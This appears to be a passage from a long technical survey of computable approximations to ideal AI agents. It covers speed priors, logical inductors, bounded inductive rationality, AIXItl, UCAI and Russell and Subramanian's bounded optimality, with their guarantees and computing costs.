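Suppose there are $A$ possible actions and $B$ possible combinations of observation and reward, and the agent plans $h$ cycles ahead. The computing time per action is then of the order

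$$(AB)^h \cdot 2^l \cdot t$$

The factor $2^l$ comes from running every model, and $(AB)^h$ comes from considering every possible sequence of actions and responses over the next $h$ cycles. With two actions, two possible responses, a horizon of 10, and models of 20 bits and 1,000 steps, each action takes about $10^{15}$ steps. Extending the horizon to 20 multiplies this by about a million.

Even an agent that knew the true model would need about $(AB)^h \cdot t$ steps to search every continuation. Hutter's agent takes $2^l$ times as long as this brute-force planner, and its guarantee covers only agents of the brute-force kind, which Hutter judged "completely uninteresting from a practical point of view". In chess, for example, a program that searches every continuation in reasonable time plays very poorly, so outperforming it means little. Hutter's agent also restarts its calculations in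 every cycle, and he doubted that any practically interesting system does so.

The first criticism mostly doesn't apply to pure prediction, because the agent looks only one step ahead. In that case, the mixture competes with all predictors of at most $l$ bits and about $t/2$ steps that store nothing between predictions. To compete with cleverer planners, Hutter switched from mixing environment models to selecting among agent programs, which led to AIXItl.

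### Speed priors

A fixed limit of $t$ steps excludes any model that needs even one more. A speed prior includes every program but gives less weight to those that run longer. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior in 2002. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proved the first general results on how well such priors predict and how long they take to compute.

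Schmidhuber's prior is based on a search in phases. In phase $i$, each program $p$ of at most $i$ bits runs for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps. The prior adds up the programs that print $x$ in each phase:

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \text{ prints } x \text{ in phase } i} 2^{-|p|}$$

If $p$ takes $\tau(p,x)$ steps to print $x$, it first succeeds in the phase numbered $|p| + \log_2 \tau(p,x)$, rounded up. Up to a constant factor, the prior is therefore

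$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p \text{ prints } x} \frac{2^{-2|p|}}{\tau(p,x)}$$

The length of a program counts twice here, because a longer program gets both less running time in the search and less weight when it succeeds. Filan and colleagues propose a variant in which it counts once:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{\tau(p,x)}$$

Each program $p$ now has weight $2^{-(|p| + \log_2 \tau(p,x))}$, where the sum in brackets is the quantity that Levin's Kt minimises.

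The string in the earlier example has a 200-bit program that takes $2^{30}$ steps and a 190-bit program that takes $2^{70}$. Solomonoff's prior gives the shorter program 1,024 times the weight of the faster one. $S_{Kt}$ gives the faster program more weight, by a factor of about a billion, and so does $S_{\text{Fast}}$, by a factor of about a million.

Under both speed priors, slow programs eventually lose all influence if a sufficiently faster one prints the same sequence, but this can take a long time. Suppose a 20-bit program prints $n$ bits in $n$ steps. The proof for $S_{Kt}$ shows that programs taking more than $n^2$ steps together have at most $2^{20}/n$ times the weight of the 20-bit program. This bound falls below 1 only when the sequence is over a million bits long.

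### What a speed prior can predict

Suppose a predictor always guesses the bit that its prior makes more likely. Whenever it is wrong, the true bit had at most half of the remaining weight, so after $m$ mistakes the prior weight of the sequence so far is at most $2^{-m}$. But if a program $p$ prints the sequence, this weight never falls below $2^{-|p|}$ under Solomonoff's prior, so the predictor makes at most $|p|$ mistakes, however many bits it predicts. Under $S_{Kt}$, the speed penalty raises this bound to $|p| + \log_2 \tau(p,x)$.

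For example, if a 100-bit program takes $n^2$ steps to print $n$ bits, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most 100 mistakes. The $S_{Kt}$ predictor makes at most 139 in the first million bits, and the limit rises by two each time the sequence doubles in length.

Filan and colleagues extend the result to random sequences, provided that some program can compute their probabilities in polynomial time, at least up to a constant factor. Let $L_n$ be the expected total loss over $n$ predictions of a predictor that knows the true probabilities, where each prediction loses between 0 and 1. The expected loss of the $S_{Kt}$ predictor is then at most

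$$L_n + 2D_n + 2\sqrt{L_n D_n}, \qquad D_n = O(\log n)$$

Here $D_n$ measures how far the prior falls short of the true probabilities on a logarithmic scale. A polynomial running time divides the weight by a polynomial in $n$, so $D_n$ grows at most like $\log n$. The extra loss is then at most of order $\sqrt{n \log n}$, and the average extra loss per prediction goes to zero. For Solomonoff's predictor, $D_n$ stays below a constant for each computable distribution.

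For Schmidhuber's prior, the proof covers only sequences that a program generates deterministically in polynomial time. It fails for a record of $n$ coin tosses, which has a true probability of $2^{-n}$ and whose shortest program usually has about $n$ bits. The prior counts that length twice, so it gives the record a weight of about $2^{-2n}$. This is about $n$ bits too low, which makes the bound on the loss useless. Filan and colleagues suspect that the prior lacks the guarantee they prove for $S_{Kt}$, but this example doesn't prove that it predicts random sequences badly.

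### How long a speed prior takes to compute

We can approximate either prior by running the phases of Schmidhuber's search and adding up the weights of the programs that succeed. The first $k$ phases take $2^{k+1}(k-1) + 2$ steps, after which the uncounted part of $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is at most $2^{-k}$. Ten phases, or 18,434 steps, bring it below one thousandth.

$S_{Kt}$ is much harder to approximate, because it gives more weight to long programs that run quickly. There could be as many as $2^{k+1}$ programs of $k+1$ bits, each finishing in the $k+1$ steps it needs to read its own code. Filan and colleagues therefore guarantee only that the remainder is at most $2/(k+1)$. Under this bound, reducing the remainder to one thousandth may take 1,999 phases, or about $10^{605}$ steps.

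The prior weight of a string of $n$ bits can be exponentially small, so a useful approximation needs a remainder much smaller than that weight. The proven worst-case running time is exponential in $n$ for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ and doubly exponential, $2^{2^{O(n)}}$, for $S_{Kt}$. On a sequence that some program computes in polynomial time, these bounds fall to polynomial and exponential time, respectively. The same diagonal argument that shows AIXI is uncomputable also shows that neither prior can be computed in polynomial time on all strings.

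The table shows what each method gives up compared with Solomonoff's predictor. Hutter's mixture appears as a predictor, without the cost of planning.

| Predictor | Environments covered | Guarantee | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's | All computable distributions | Extra loss of order $\sqrt{L_n}$ | Uncomputable |
| Hutter's mixture | Models of at most $l$ bits and $t$ steps | At most $l$ mistakes if the true model is deterministic | About $2^l t$ per prediction |
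| $S_{Kt}$ | Distributions computable in polynomial time, up to a constant factor | Extra loss of order $\sqrt{n \log n}$ | Up to doubly exponential |
| $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | Deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time | Mistakes of order $\log n$ | Up to exponential |

Fixing the limits in advance makes faster prediction possible. Filan and colleagues cite a 1989 result by Vladimir Vovk, who chose a polynomial as the time limit for models and let each read only a logarithmic number of program bits. A polynomial-time predictor can succeed on all the models within those limits. But it may fail on a model that needs a larger polynomial, whereas $S_{Kt}$ handles every polynomial time limit.

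### Beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

A different approach requires only that no opponent with limited computing time can take unlimited advantage of the agent's mistakes. The agent does not have to approximate an ideal one.

This approach began with beliefs about mathematics. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, consider someone who knows how to compute pi but hasn't had time to work out its 87,653rd digit. That person can reduce their uncertainty by calculating, but not by observing the world. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty, because whatever follows from a statement must be at least as probable as the statement. If the digit is 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of $1+1=2$.

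Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each day, the reasoner sets its prices, and a separate process adds newly proved theorems to a list. A trader is a program that takes the day number n and computes, in time polynomial in n, a strategy for buying and selling shares that day.

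We judge a trader by valuing its trades in every world consistent with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses, measured by these values, are bounded and its possible gains are unbounded. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits them, and a reasoner with such prices is called a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of a sentence kept swinging below 40 cents and back above 60. A trader could repeatedly buy a share below 40 cents and sell it above 60, gaining at least 20 cents each time and never holding more than one share. Its profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually settle.

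Traders' orders must also vary continuously with prices. Otherwise, a trader could profit at any price from a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, by buying it below 50 cents and selling it at any other price. If orders vary continuously, a trader who buys at some prices and sells at others must neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

### Building a logical inductor

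The algorithm combines all efficient traders into one. It lists them and gives trader number $k$ every possible budget of $b$ dollars, scaling down its trades by a factor of $2^{-k-b}$. The total that the combined trader can lose is then at most

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\sum_{b=1}^{\infty} b\,2^{-k-b} = 2 \text{ dollars}$$

If any one trader could make unlimited profits, the combined trader could too, since the others would lose at most two dollars in total. Each day, the algorithm therefore looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. The combined trader's total profits stay bounded, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

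Many guarantees follow from this criterion. A logical inductor's probabilities become consistent in the limit. If no efficient method can predict the digits of pi, the probability the inductor assigns to the $n$-th digit being a 7 approaches 10% as $n$ grows. The inductor can also learn a pattern among mathematical statements long before anyone proves the individual cases, provided a program can write the pattern down in polynomial time.

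No general method can compute deadlines for these guarantees. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function gives, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of one dollar. Such a function would let us decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do. We would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a price that missed the deadline for some margin. A logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence eventually stays at least some fixed amount below one dollar, so one of the two searches would always succeed. The result doesn't rule out computable deadlines for special families of sentences.

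Changing the prices on any finite number of days also doesn't affect whether the criterion holds, so a reasoner can have absurd beliefs for a million days and still satisfy it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives neither an upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do nor an effective estimate of the computation it needs for a given task. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and makes no decisions, even about what to think about next.

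### Agents that test promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a related criterion for decisions. The agent faces an endless series of choices. In round $n$, it picks one of finitely many options, estimates the reward as $e_n$, and receives a reward $r_n$ between 0 and 1. It also considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option in every round and promises a reward $h_n$. The list might contain all programs of up to 8 megabytes, or all programs that run within some time limit.

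The agent must meet two conditions. It must not overestimate its rewards on average in the limit:

$$\limsup_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (e_n - r_n) \le 0$$

It must also have grounds for rejecting a hypothesis, which it does whenever the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If it rejects one infinitely often, it must keep testing it by following its recommendations in some set of rounds $M$. The hypothesis's record on these tests,

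$$\sum_{n \in M,\ n \le N} (r_n - h_n)$$

must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it. The agent can therefore keep ignoring a high promise only if its tests keep showing that the promise is too high.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two rewards. One is the value of a remote binary digit of pi, a different digit each round, and the other is a known amount that alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. A hypothesis that recommends the known amount and promises exactly that reward is always accurate, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least that high. If the agent can't predict the digits, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises slightly under 0.5 also does well when tested. The agent's estimates must therefore approach or exceed 0.5 in rounds where the known amount is 0.3, and 0.6 in rounds where it is 0.6. Because the agent can't overestimate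 on average, its average reward must be at least 0.55 in the limit. To achieve this, it must take the digit when the known amount is 0.3 and the known amount when it is 0.6.

If each decision includes an option that guarantees at least a certain reward, and a program can efficiently identify that option and compute the guaranteed amount, the agent's average reward in the limit is at least the average of those amounts. A similar guarantee holds for options whose rewards look random to the agent.

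### Choices that depend on the agent

The criterion also works when the environment predicts the agent. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, the first option always pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all the consequences of its own program would know which option it was about to take and would prefer the other, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the first option almost always, because a hypothesis that recommends this option with an estimated reward of 0.5 is always right.

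Regret, the usual standard for learning from experience, compares the agent's reward with what the best fixed option would have yielded in the same rounds. Strangely, an agent with less reward can have less regret here. An agent that always takes the first option gets 0.5 per round, but the second option would have yielded 1, so its regret is 0.5. An agent that alternates between them gets only 0.25 per round, but its regret is also 0.25, because either option alone would have averaged 0.5. No deterministic agent has lower regret. Randomising can lower regret if the environment can't predict the random numbers, but Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible to require rational agents to randomise.

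### The price of waiting for the limit

Oesterheld and colleagues build their agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. The winner pays the reward it promised, chooses the agent's action and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that repeatedly earns less than it promised runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that one that has run out can be tested again. Each hypothesis's total allowance must grow without limit over time, while the combined allowance of all hypotheses, averaged over rounds, must go to zero.

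This takes little computing time. If each hypothesis takes time of order $g(n)$ in round $n$, the agent can run in time of order $g(n)\,q(n)$, where $q$ grows to infinity as slowly as we like. Some extra factor is unavoidable because, except in trivial cases, no agent that runs in time of order $g(n)$ can satisfy the criterion for all hypotheses that take time of that order. Hutter's mixture takes $2^l$ times as long as a single model.

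The saving comes from spreading the tests over infinitely many rounds. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, hypothesis number $i$ receives an allowance of $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$. From its allowance alone, hypothesis number 1,000 would need about $10^{217{,}000}$ rounds to accumulate the 0.5 it needs to promise a reward of 0.5. An allowance of $1/(\sqrt{n}\, i^2)$ also meets the conditions and reduces this to about 60 billion rounds, but it weakens the limit on how much the agent may overestimate its rewards in the meantime.

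Oesterheld and colleagues accept that their agents behave reasonably only in the limit. They argue that no theory could tell us how best to use ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem, or at what odds to bet on an unproved conjecture today. Their agents also maximise only the current round's reward, whereas AIXI plans for its whole future. But Oesterheld and colleagues give a general method for building their agents, whereas designing the best program for a particular machine is hard in general.

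## Can one agent match every program of bounded length and time?

Hutter's mixture of environment models is guaranteed to compete only with brute-force planners. To compete with cleverer agents, Hutter limited the length and running time of agent programs instead of models of the world. He designed his agent, AIXItl, to do at least as well as every agent program of at most $l$ bits and $t$ steps per action, whatever method the program uses.

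The argument assumes that some program of reasonable length acts intelligently in reasonable time, which Hutter calls "the very basis of AI". If that program has at most $l$ bits, it is one of fewer than $2^{l+1}$ strings. An agent that runs them all also runs the intelligent one, even though nobody knows which it is. Hutter compares this to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually types Shakespeare. Running the programs takes a lot of time, but the hard part is choosing between them, because each program suggests an action in every cycle and the agent can take only one.

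### Scoring programs by future reward

Past rewards are a poor guide to which program is best. The agent sees only the consequences of the action it took, not what the other suggestions would have earned. Hutter's ideal score is the one AIXI uses, future reward averaged over all environments and weighted by simplicity. For a program $p$ after a history $h$, it is

$$V(p \mid h) = \sum_{q \text{ consistent with } h} 2^{-|q|}\, R(p,q)$$

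where $R(p,q)$ is the total reward that $p$ would collect from the environment program $q$ between now and the agent's horizon. The weights don't add up to 1, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

In the earlier AIXI example, with environment programs of 10 and 13 bits, an agent program that goes left scores $1 \times 2^{-10} = 8/8192$ and one that goes right scores $5 \times 2^{-13} = 5/8192$, so going left scores higher, as it did for AIXI.

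No program can compute this score in general, but if rewards are never negative, an estimate can approach it from below, as with Solomonoff's prior. Estimating the score by brute force for every candidate would take far too long, so Hutter requires each candidate to supply an estimate of its own score.

### Claims that need a proof

What Hutter calls an extended program outputs a number $w$, its claimed reward, with each action, and must produce both within $t$ steps. Its input includes the actions AIXItl actually took, since these may differ from the ones the program suggested. The program can also keep its working memory from one cycle to the next, unlike the models in Hutter's mixture.

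If AIXItl simply followed the highest claim, a program that printed a trillion in every cycle would always win, however badly it acted. Hutter therefore admits only programs that never overstate their score. A program $p$ is a valid approximation if its claim $w(p,h)$ satisfies

$$w(p,h) \le V(p \mid h) \quad \text{for every history } h$$

Understating is allowed. A program that always prints 0 is a valid approximation, for example, because no score is negative.

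Suppose that after some history, program A has a score of 5 and a claim of 5, B has a score of 9 and a claim of 2, and C has a score of 1 and a claim of 1,000. The condition excludes C because its claim exceeds its score. AIXItl then follows A because A's claim is higher than B's, even though B would score higher.

Testing cannot establish that a program is a valid approximation, because the condition covers infinitely many histories and nobody can compute the score on its right-hand side. Hutter therefore requires a proof of at most $l_P$ bits in a formal logical system.

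Such proofs exist for programs whose claims are as good as we like. For example, a program can spend $i$ steps approximating the best possible score from below, then print its estimate and the corresponding action. Its construction guarantees that it never overstates. As $i$ grows, its claim after any given history approaches the best possible score, but how long this takes depends on the history. A program can also check each claim and print 0 unless it can justify a higher number. The proof then only has to show that this check works.

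Reasoning about an environment can also replace running it. Suppose a 20-bit environment program takes $2^{60}$ steps per cycle, while a 1,000-bit program gives the same responses quickly. An agent program can predict with the fast version. If it has a proof that the two are equivalent, its claim can include the slow version's weight of $2^{-20}$ as well as the fast version's $2^{-1000}$. Hutter's mixture would leave out the slow program unless $t$ were at least $2^{60}$.

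### The algorithm

AIXItl does the following before its first action:

1. It writes out every string of $l_P$ bits and checks whether the string is a proof that some program $p$ is a valid approximation. If so, it keeps $p$.
2. It discards every program longer than $l$ bits.
3. It adds a timer to each remaining program. If the program has not produced a claim and an action within $t$ steps, the timer stops it, sets its claim to 0 and supplies an arbitrary action.

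It then repeats three steps in every cycle:

4. It gives the latest action, observation and reward to all the remaining programs and runs them.
5. It takes the action suggested by the program with the highest claim.
6. It receives the next observation and reward from the environment.

The program with the highest claim can change from one cycle to the next, so AIXItl may follow many different programs during its life.

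### What the theorem compares

Hutter calls a program $p$ "effectively more or equally intelligent" than $p'$ if its claim is at least as high after every history:

$$p \succeq^c p' \iff w(p,h) \ge w(p',h) \quad \text{for every history } h$$

The main theorem is that AIXItl stands in this relation to every program $p$ that has at most $l$ bits, takes at most $t$ steps per cycle, and has a proof of at most $l_P$ bits that it is a valid approximation. This holds because AIXItl runs every such $p$ and always adopts the highest claim, which can't be lower than $p$'s.

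The relation is weaker than its name suggests because it compares claims rather than rewards. The highest claim is a lower bound on the score of the program that made it, but only if that program stays in control until the horizon and runs without a timer, neither of which AIXItl guarantees.

AIXItl may switch programs halfway through a plan. Suppose a program with a claim of 8 starts a ten-cycle plan. In the second cycle it can't justify any claim within $t$ steps, so it prints a claim of 0, although the plan is still good. Another program with a claim of 1 takes over and abandons the plan. Hutter acknowledges that a program may steer the environment into a situation that only it can handle, and compares this to taking over another player's chess game. Changing players between games does no harm, so Hutter expects little trouble when the environment consists of independent episodes.

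A stronger condition on claims would make switching safe. Suppose the agent's life has a fixed last cycle, and no program's claim ever exceeds its expected reward in the coming cycle plus its expected claim in the next. AIXItl's expected future reward is then at least the highest current claim, because it leaves a program only for one whose claim is at least as high. The program in the example breaks this condition when its claim drops from 8 to 0.

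The timer causes a separate problem because AIXItl looks for a proof about the original program and adds the timer afterwards. A program might quickly print a high claim based on a plan to break a code in the next cycle, which would take it a trillion years. The claim is valid for the original program, but the timer stops the program after its first action, before it can break the code. Requiring a proof about the version with the timer would close this gap, and stating the limit $t$ would take only a few more bits.

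### The cost of an action

The computing time per cycle is of the order

$$2^l \cdot t$$

because AIXItl may have to run about $2^l$ programs for $t$ steps each. With $l = 100$ and $t$ equal to one billion, this is about $1.3 \times 10^{39}$ steps for every action. A computer that performed $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. And 100 bits is a very tight limit, about the size of twelve typed characters. Each extra bit doubles the time, so a limit of 1,000 bits would require about $10^{310}$ steps per action.

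The set-up takes even longer, because AIXItl has to check $2^{l_P}$ possible proofs. Hutter's 2000 paper puts the set-up time at the order of $l_P \cdot 2^{l_P}$. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which Hutter wrote in 2003 and published in 2007, raises it to

$$l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$$

on the grounds that checking one proof takes time of the order $l_P^2$. For proofs of 1,000 bits, the correction multiplies the set-up time by 1,000, from about $10^{304}$ steps to about $10^{307}$. This sounds large, but allowing proofs ten bits longer would have the same effect.

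A proof about a program has to mention the program, so Hutter expects $l_P$ to be much larger than $l$. With $l = 100$, $l_P = 1{,}000$ and $t = 10^9$, the set-up would take as much computing time as about $10^{268}$ of AIXItl's actions. The usual summary of AIXItl's running time as $2^l \cdot t$ omits the set-up time.

Hutter uses encrypted messages to illustrate how much computation time AIXItl can need. AIXI can learn to decrypt a message from very little evidence, because the method has a short description: find the two prime factors of the public key and use them. AIXI's formula doesn't account for the time it takes to find the factors. AIXItl could in theory find them too, given enough set-up time, but no practical amount would be enough. It could succeed, for example, by trying a program that already contains a factor, but if the factor has 1,024 bits, AIXItl has to consider more than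 $2^{1024}$ programs, which is no faster than testing every possible factor.

### A winner from outside the class

AIXItl's own program is short. It consists of fixed instructions and the three limits, so its length grows only with the logarithm of $l \cdot t \cdot l_P$. In the example, the three numbers take about 47 bits, plus a few to separate them. The fixed part would probably exceed 100 bits because it has to define a logical system and a universal machine, but AIXItl fits easily within its own length limit when $l$ is large.

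AIXItl matches programs that take $t$ steps per action, but it needs about $2^l$ times as many steps itself, so it exceeds the time limit on those programs. It can't run on a computer that can perform only $t$ steps per action. The question behind bounded optimality is which program to run on such a computer instead, and the theorem doesn't identify one.

Hutter would have preferred an agent that matched all the others within $t$ steps, but suspected that none exists. Some program within the limits has the highest expected reward at the start, because the limits allow only finitely many programs. But AIXItl's claim has to be at least as high as every other program's after every history. If one program can justify the highest claims in chess and another in navigation, a single program of $l$ bits may be too short to do both.

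### Good programs that AIXItl overlooks

A program can act well but have a claim too low for AIXItl to select it. Suppose a chess program has learned from millions of games to recognise promising positions. It plays superbly, but it can't derive a lower bound on its reward averaged over all environments that fit the history, so its claim has to be 0 or close to it. AIXItl will instead select a much weaker player whose claim is easier to justify. A lookup table of excellent moves has the same problem.

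Hutter doubts that any program beyond a certain level of complexity produces good actions without some kind of justification. This is plausible, since a strong chess program usually estimates its prospects for each move. But Hutter concedes that the program might not be able to turn its justification into a bound on $V(p \mid h)$ in reasonable time. An estimate that is usually right is not enough, because a valid approximation must not overstate its score after any history.

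The theorem covers every program within the limits that has a short enough proof, but it guarantees only that AIXItl will match the program's claim. If the best program's claim is always 0, AIXItl satisfies the theorem whatever it does. This seems to be AIXItl's most serious limitation apart from the computation it requires.

Some programs never overstate their score but have no proof of this within $l_P$ bits, and for others no proof exists. This is less serious, because a programmer can often add a safeguard that prints 0 unless the program has verified its claim. The proof then has to cover only the safeguard and can ignore the complicated method that chooses the actions. But the checking must also fit within the $t$ steps, and a program that can't verify its claim in time prints 0. AIXItl needs only a proof that a program doesn't overstate its score, so Legg's theorem about unprovable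 predictors, which concerns proofs that a program is powerful, is not a direct obstacle.

### Are the limits on agents or on environments?

AIXItl limits the length and running time of agent programs. The score that bounds these programs' claims still covers every environment program, however long or slow. Many descriptions wrongly apply the limits to environment models instead. In an encyclopedia entry, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes AIXItl as a version of AIXI that considers only hypotheses within the two limits, and so needs only "an unphysically large finite computer". The survey *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) likewise applies the length limit to models of environments. These descriptions fit Hutter's earlier mixture. Sunehag notes that Hutter considered limits on both environment models and the agent's policies.

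For example, suppose the true environment is a 5,000-bit program and $l$ is 1,000. The mixture excludes this environment, while AIXItl's score includes it with a weight of only $2^{-5000}$. A 1,000-bit program may still act well in this environment without containing a full model of it.

### UCAI, an agent without a length limit

The same confusion affects the best-known attempt to improve on AIXItl. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) introduces Unlimited Computable AI, or UCAI. UCAI keeps AIXI's formula, including the search over all future actions, but requires environment programs to be written in a language in which every program halts. One example is a typed lambda calculus whose rules for combining functions exclude infinite loops. UCAI therefore needs no timer for its models.

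UCAI doesn't limit the length of environment programs either, so it has to evaluate an infinite sum. This is possible because the programs' weights add up to 1. Suppose the agent's total reward lies between 0 and 1, and UCAI has run enough programs to account for 99% of the weight. If these contribute 0.60 to the value of going left and 0.50 to the value of going right, the remaining programs can add at most 0.01 to either, so UCAI can go left without running them. This wouldn't work for AIXI, because a program that hasn't responded yet might never respond.

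Katayama proves that this procedure can compute the value of every action to any desired precision. Exact ties are still a problem, as they are for any agent that computes values digit by digit. Katayama avoids them by reducing the weight of each environment program by a random fraction of at most $2^{-64}$. The proof considers, for each action, an environment program that reproduces the history so far and then gives the highest reward forever if the agent takes that action now, and the lowest reward otherwise. The random change in this program's weight affects the value of that action differently from the others. With probability 1, no two actions then have exactly the same value, and UCAI always reaches a decision.

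This may take a very long time. If two actions would have tied without the random changes, their values now differ by at most about $2^{-64}$. To separate them, UCAI has to account for all but that fraction of the total weight, which means running every valid program shorter than about 64 bits. There could be more than $10^{18}$ of these programs, and UCAI has to compute their responses to every sequence of future actions up to its horizon.

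### Is UCAI more powerful?

Katayama argues that UCAI is more powerful because a typed lambda calculus can simulate a Turing machine with any time limit, and because UCAI has no length limit. The claim is correct when UCAI is compared with Hutter's mixture, since UCAI covers every environment in the mixture and many more.

It is not correct for AIXItl, whose score includes every computable environment. UCAI leaves some of these out, as another version of the diagonal argument shows. A program can list all the environment programs in UCAI's language and, in cycle $n$, respond differently from the $n$-th program. It always responds, because every program on the list halts, but it can't be written in UCAI's language, because it differs from every program on the list.

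Katayama doubts that such omissions matter in the real world. An environment can still carry out an unlimited computation by spreading it over many cycles, as a physical computer does while an agent watches it. UCAI only requires the language to guarantee in advance that the environment's response in each cycle takes finite time. This is a reasonable defence of UCAI's choice of environments, but it doesn't show that UCAI covers more environments than AIXItl.

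UCAI has a stronger form of optimality. By definition, no agent has a higher expected reward under UCAI's own weighting of environments, whereas AIXItl only matches the highest justified reward estimate produced by some program. But to achieve this, UCAI drops any fixed limit on its running time. A program that always halts may still run for longer than the age of the universe, and Katayama gives no bound on the time per action. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, UCAI has the same problem with computing time as AIXItl.

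Katayama maintains that UCAI is better than AIXItl even when each action has a deadline. UCAI can stop at the deadline and choose among the actions that look best so far, and it skips longer environment programs when the shorter ones already determine the best action. But short programs have the most weight, so UCAI often can't skip them even if they are extremely slow. If a 5-bit program takes $10^{100}$ steps to respond, about 3% of the weight remains undecided at any realistic deadline. Katayama doesn't prove that UCAI would outperform AIXItl with a deadline.

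### Attempts to reduce the cost

Hutter recognised that AIXItl's blind search was its weak point. Genetic algorithms or better theorem provers might find good programs and proofs sooner, but he remarked that this "transferred the AI problem just to a different level", because someone would then have to design an intelligent search.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* proposes to let the agent improve its own search. It objects that AIXItl searches for proofs by a fixed method, so it can never escape a slowdown that is typically far above $10^{1000}$. The factor $2^l$ alone exceeds this when $l$ is above about 3,320 bits, or 415 bytes. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the change will increase its expected reward. In principle it could remove an enormous slowdown this way. But it has to find the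 first such proof with its initial search method, and a useful proof may not exist or may take too long to find.

More recent work has mostly taken other approaches. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) presents practical approximations that exclude most of the environments AIXI considers. One covers only environments in which the next observation depends on a limited number of recent events. Context tree weighting uses the structure shared by models of these environments to update them together instead of running each one separately. The agent then plans by sampling possible futures instead of searching them all. A reader commenting on *New intro textbook on AIXI*, a forum announcement, found only a little original mathematics in the book.

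Catt's (2022) thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes AIXItl as running in time of order $t$, using space of order $l$ and converging to AIXI as both limits grow. The time and space bounds are right for the programs that AIXItl competes with, but not for AIXItl itself. It takes time of order $t \cdot 2^l$ per action and has to store the working memory of up to about $2^l$ programs between cycles.

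Hutter wrote only that he expected AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense", and in the later version he added that $l_P$ has to grow too. For an agent that looks a finite number of cycles ahead, the highest claim after any given history approaches the best possible score as the limits rise, so AIXItl's action becomes nearly optimal. For an endless life under AIXI's original definition of value, raising the limits may not make its actions nearly optimal, because running AIXItl with higher and higher limits is a computation in the limit, and Leike and Hutter showed that this can be insufficient.

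*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours reflective AIXI, another variant of AIXI, for agents that are part of their own world. It can reason about environments that contain other agents like itself, and a randomised program can approximate it increasingly well over time. But reflective AIXI has no limit on computing time, so it doesn't solve the problem AIXItl was designed for.

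## What is the best program a given machine can run?

AIXItl is far slower than the programs it is compared with, so it doesn't help someone who needs a good program for a particular computer. Russell and Subramanian worked on this problem in 1995, five years before Hutter introduced AIXI. They call a program bounded optimal if no other program for the same machine has a higher expected score in the environments it will face.

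### How a machine turns a program into a policy

Russell and Subramanian treat the machine $M$ as a fixed interpreter. At each time step, $M$ takes the program, the program's internal state and the latest observation. It runs as many instructions as fit into the step, then returns a new internal state and an action. If the program hasn't reached a decision, the action is null or repeats the previous one. A program's policy on $M$ is the resulting mapping from observation sequences to actions. A policy is feasible if some program for $M$ produces it.

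A program's policy therefore depends on the speed of the machine. Suppose a program needs three time steps to work out a reply and ignores new observations in the meantime. It reads the first observation and replies at the end of the third step, when the world may already have changed. On a machine three times as fast, the same program replies to every observation within the same step. These are two different policies, and the slower machine may have no program that carries out the second policy.

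### Choosing programs instead of actions

A perfectly rational agent follows the policy with the highest expected score among all policies:

$$f^* = \arg\max_{f} V(f)$$

The machine doesn't appear in this formula, so $f^*$ is usually not feasible. Russell and Subramanian instead take the maximum over $\mathcal{L}_M$, the set of programs that $M$ can run:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(p, M)$$

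Here $V(p, M)$ is the average score of program $p$ when $M$ runs it. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory that plays chess under tournament rules against human grandmasters. $2^{2^{26}}$ programs fit in that memory, but only a small fraction of them play legal chess. Russell and Subramanian did not identify the best one, but it must exist. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Russell says the purpose of the idea was to define intelligence in a way that necessarily has a solution.

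Artificial intelligence research had mostly studied a different standard, which Russell and Subramanian call calculative rationality. A calculatively rational program eventually returns the action that would have been best when it started computing. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) describes this standard as a requirement of computability but not of complexity. A chess program that meets it finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long.

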